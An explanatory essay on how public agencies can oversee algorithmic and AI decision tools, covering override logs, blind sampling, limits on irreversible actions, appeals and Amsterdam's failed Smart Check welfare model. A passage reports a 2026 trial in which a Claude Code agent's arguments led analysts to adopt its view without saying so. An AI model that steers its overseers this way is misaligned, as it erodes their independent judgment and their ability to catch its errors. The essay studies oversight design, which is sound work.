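Some evidence is more favorable to human review than Green's survey suggests. Allegheny's screeners often resisted scores that were too low, which Green acknowledges as an exception. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that human judgment added substantial predictive value where several models agreed. But not everyone with useful information necessarily uses it well. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), a procedure that kept some doctors and replaced others with an algorithm raised the true positive rate by 46.6 percent and cut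 the false positive rate by 10.1 percent.

Newer experiments also have mixed results. The latest results from Colorado suggest that workers with a score can make better decisions than workers without one, though the trial did not test whether they could catch a bad score. The 2026 trial with Claude Code supports Green, because experienced analysts usually adopted the agent's preference and seldom mentioned it when explaining their choices.

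So people may sometimes be able to oversee algorithms, but an agency should not assume that its own staff can. Green wants agencies to test whether people can oversee a tool before adopting it, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. Agencies would also have to publish a justification for using the tool and get it approved by the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments need the council's approval to use. Green's process would be slower than telling a caseworker to check each result, and a council could still approve a bad tool.

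An agency could test an agent's supervisors by planting errors in closed or invented cases and counting how many they catch. Allegheny accidentally ran a similar test on cases involving real families.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

People who see a score first may look for reasons to agree with it. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice.

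Teams in Douglas County recorded their judgment before seeing the score, and they hardly ever changed their decisions afterward. Recording a judgment first may therefore protect people from a bad score but prevent a good one from helping. An experiment that randomly varied the order could test this.

Making a judgment before seeing the forecast may protect people less when an agent argues for its forecast, since analysts in the Claude Code trial often switched to its view when the two disagreed. The agent could show its forecast first and give its arguments only after the person has replied.

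If an agent acts without approval, there is no human judgment to record. The agency could have someone judge a random sample of the agent's cases without seeing what the agent did. This would take staff time, but far less than reviewing every case.

### Logging overrides and checking them later

A log of overrides is most useful if the agency later compares the overrides with outcomes, as the bail study did. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities.

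A single bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a supervisor closes 100 referrals after correctly judging that each child has a 3 percent chance of serious harm. About three of those children will be harmed, and those decisions will look like mistakes in hindsight. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that reviewers should judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time.

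Agencies need to compare groups of similar cases, including cases where staff followed the score. If they examine only overrides that ended badly, staff will learn that agreeing with the score is safer. Allegheny's workers already felt some pressure to agree, and having to write a reason for overriding the score added to it. An agency could reduce both problems by asking for a reason in a random sample of all decisions.

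An agent's log should include the actions people stopped as well as those they allowed. It should also record when the agent departed from its usual rule, because people might not notice otherwise.

### Limits on actions that are hard to undo

Limits on irreversible actions give people time to find an error before it does lasting damage. The evidence for them comes from cases rather than trials. Michigan wrongly accused people of fraud based on its software's findings and took their wages and tax refunds. It later required a person to verify each finding. Wang and colleagues report that parents in the Netherlands who were wrongly accused of benefit fraud were left with debts, some of hundreds of thousands of euros. Withholding a payment can also do lasting harm, even if the money is paid later, because a family may miss its rent in the meantime.

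Waiting can do harm too. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the harm from waiting if it is, and W the harm from acting if it is not. Acting at once is better than waiting for a review only if

pL > (1 − p)W

If p is 30 percent, the harm from waiting must be more than 2.3 times the harm from acting wrongly. A child who may be in danger tonight could meet that test, while a suspected error in a benefit claim seldom would.

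The dental agent could text the patient on Tuesday but keep the slot open until Wednesday afternoon. A daily cap on cancellations would also help, because software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of patients before anyone complains. These safeguards would leave a few slots empty.

### Notice and appeal

Notice and appeal let people correct facts that an agency has wrong, but they can work badly when the agency doesn't explain its decision. Idaho, for example, cut disabled residents' Medicaid assistance by 20 to 30 percent without giving a reason. The ACLU brought a class action and, with the help of experts, worked out how the system calculated benefits. According to Liu and colleagues, the ACLU found that many results were essentially arbitrary. The state and a private company had tried to withhold the assessment instructions as a trade secret. A judge ordered the state to disclose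 and test the assessment, but the litigation continued. One of the residents' lawyers told the US Senate that decades-long class actions are "not a viable plan" for governing AI.

A proper appeal needs staff who can explain the decision and change it. Wang and colleagues argue that this requirement undercuts the savings that attract agencies to automation. For example, if software saves 15 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, it saves 2,500 hours. If 7 percent of people appeal and each appeal takes three hours of staff time, appeals use up 2,100 of those hours.

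Appeals also miss many errors. Few Dutch claimants objected, and a young child cannot appeal when a screener wrongly closes their referral. Agencies therefore also need random checks.

Before its action takes effect, an agent should send the person affected a notice with the facts it relied on and a way to reach a human. A patient who learns that the agent counted two missed appointments can reply that the practice canceled one of them.

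### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined many of these safeguards when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. The city began designing it in 2019 and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

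The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain. It consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff also got training and instructions on the risk of trusting the model too much.

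The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, wanted the city to stop. It wrote in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city had dropped some variables after the council's earlier comments, but the city went ahead with the model.

The first test of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model had no consequences for applicants. Staff reinvestigated recent applications that the model had flagged to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

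The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigation. The nationality gap nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

In mid-2023 the city ran the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the right ones. The bias had also changed direction:

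| Who or what chose the applications | Groups with more wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men, people without Dutch nationality |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

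Part of the problem was probably that the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of real applicants. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though it may be partly chance. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of them, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if women and men were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

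Whether the first model looked fair also depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones, so it looked biased against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch had done nothing to warrant a flag, so a flag was less reliable for the Dutch. The city chose to equalize the first measure between the two groups because a needless investigation is a burden. Reweighting for nationality then increased the gap between parents and other applicants.

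Before making the tool permanent, the city tested it in a live pilot and found that it failed the city's own standards. The pilot was necessary because the tool had passed the earlier tests. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot could show that the model was biased but not whether it was more biased than caseworkers would have been with the same applicants.

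That comparison matters because the city went back to caseworkers, and its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it. Stopping the pilot was reasonable because the model had shown no benefit to justify its risks. The testing would have been more successful if the city had then examined its caseworkers as closely as the model.

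### Should some predictions not drive decisions at all?

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought no amount of testing could justify Smart Check. Wang and colleagues argue more generally against "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They consider it illegitimate by default and would require developers to justify it rather than critics to prove harm.

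In one thought experiment, a state grants driver's licenses to teenagers according to their predicted chance of an accident. Wealth and neighborhood predict accidents, so families move to richer areas. Teenagers who pass come to assume they are safe and drive less carefully, while those who fail cannot find out why. Accidents fall at first but soon start to rise again.

The researchers checked eight real systems, including Allegheny's, for seven flaws. The flaws include poor proxies, unpredictable outcomes, people gaming the system, and good predictions that lead to bad decisions. They found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system. But in more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to developers' secrecy. They also chose especially consequential systems, so the result does not show how common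 the flaws are elsewhere.

Defenders reply that human decisions have many of the same flaws. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that a fair assessment must consider how agencies would screen reports without the tool. It cites Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate that, among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the county introduced the tool. Two of those researchers helped build the tool, but comparing screening with and without it is the right kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues add that, across decades of research, statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten those of human experts.

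The two positions overlap. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and say that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. All four also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' paper, which treats the existing process as one of the options an agency should compare.

Comparing a tool with unaided human judgment is the right way to decide whether it has made things worse, but agencies should also compare it with other options. They could use simple categories, spend the money on more help, or hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. New York could award its 100 housing vouchers by lottery and learn how much a voucher helps by comparing winners with losers. A lottery would be a poor way to decide which children to protect, and Wang and colleagues think it may also be unsuitable for setting bail.

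An agent may make decisions that nobody made under the existing process. If nobody at the dental practice used to review each patient's record of missed appointments, the agent's mistakes would add to a receptionist's mistakes rather than replace them.

### What funders and laws require

For its 2026 grants for predictive models in child welfare, the US Administration for Children and Families asked applicants how they would monitor their models, measure outcomes and use the results. But its scoring criteria for evaluation did not include a comparison group or an outside evaluator. Evaluation was worth 10 of 120 points, the same as the bonus for joining a federal foster-home initiative. Applicants had to say what share of the money would go to evaluation, but the criteria set no minimum. A grantee could still run a randomized holdout. Ten jurisdictions are starting at about the same time,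 so the agency could learn much more if several used the same design.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties, including registration and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EU privacy law already restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, but Green warns that an agency may be able to avoid that restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.
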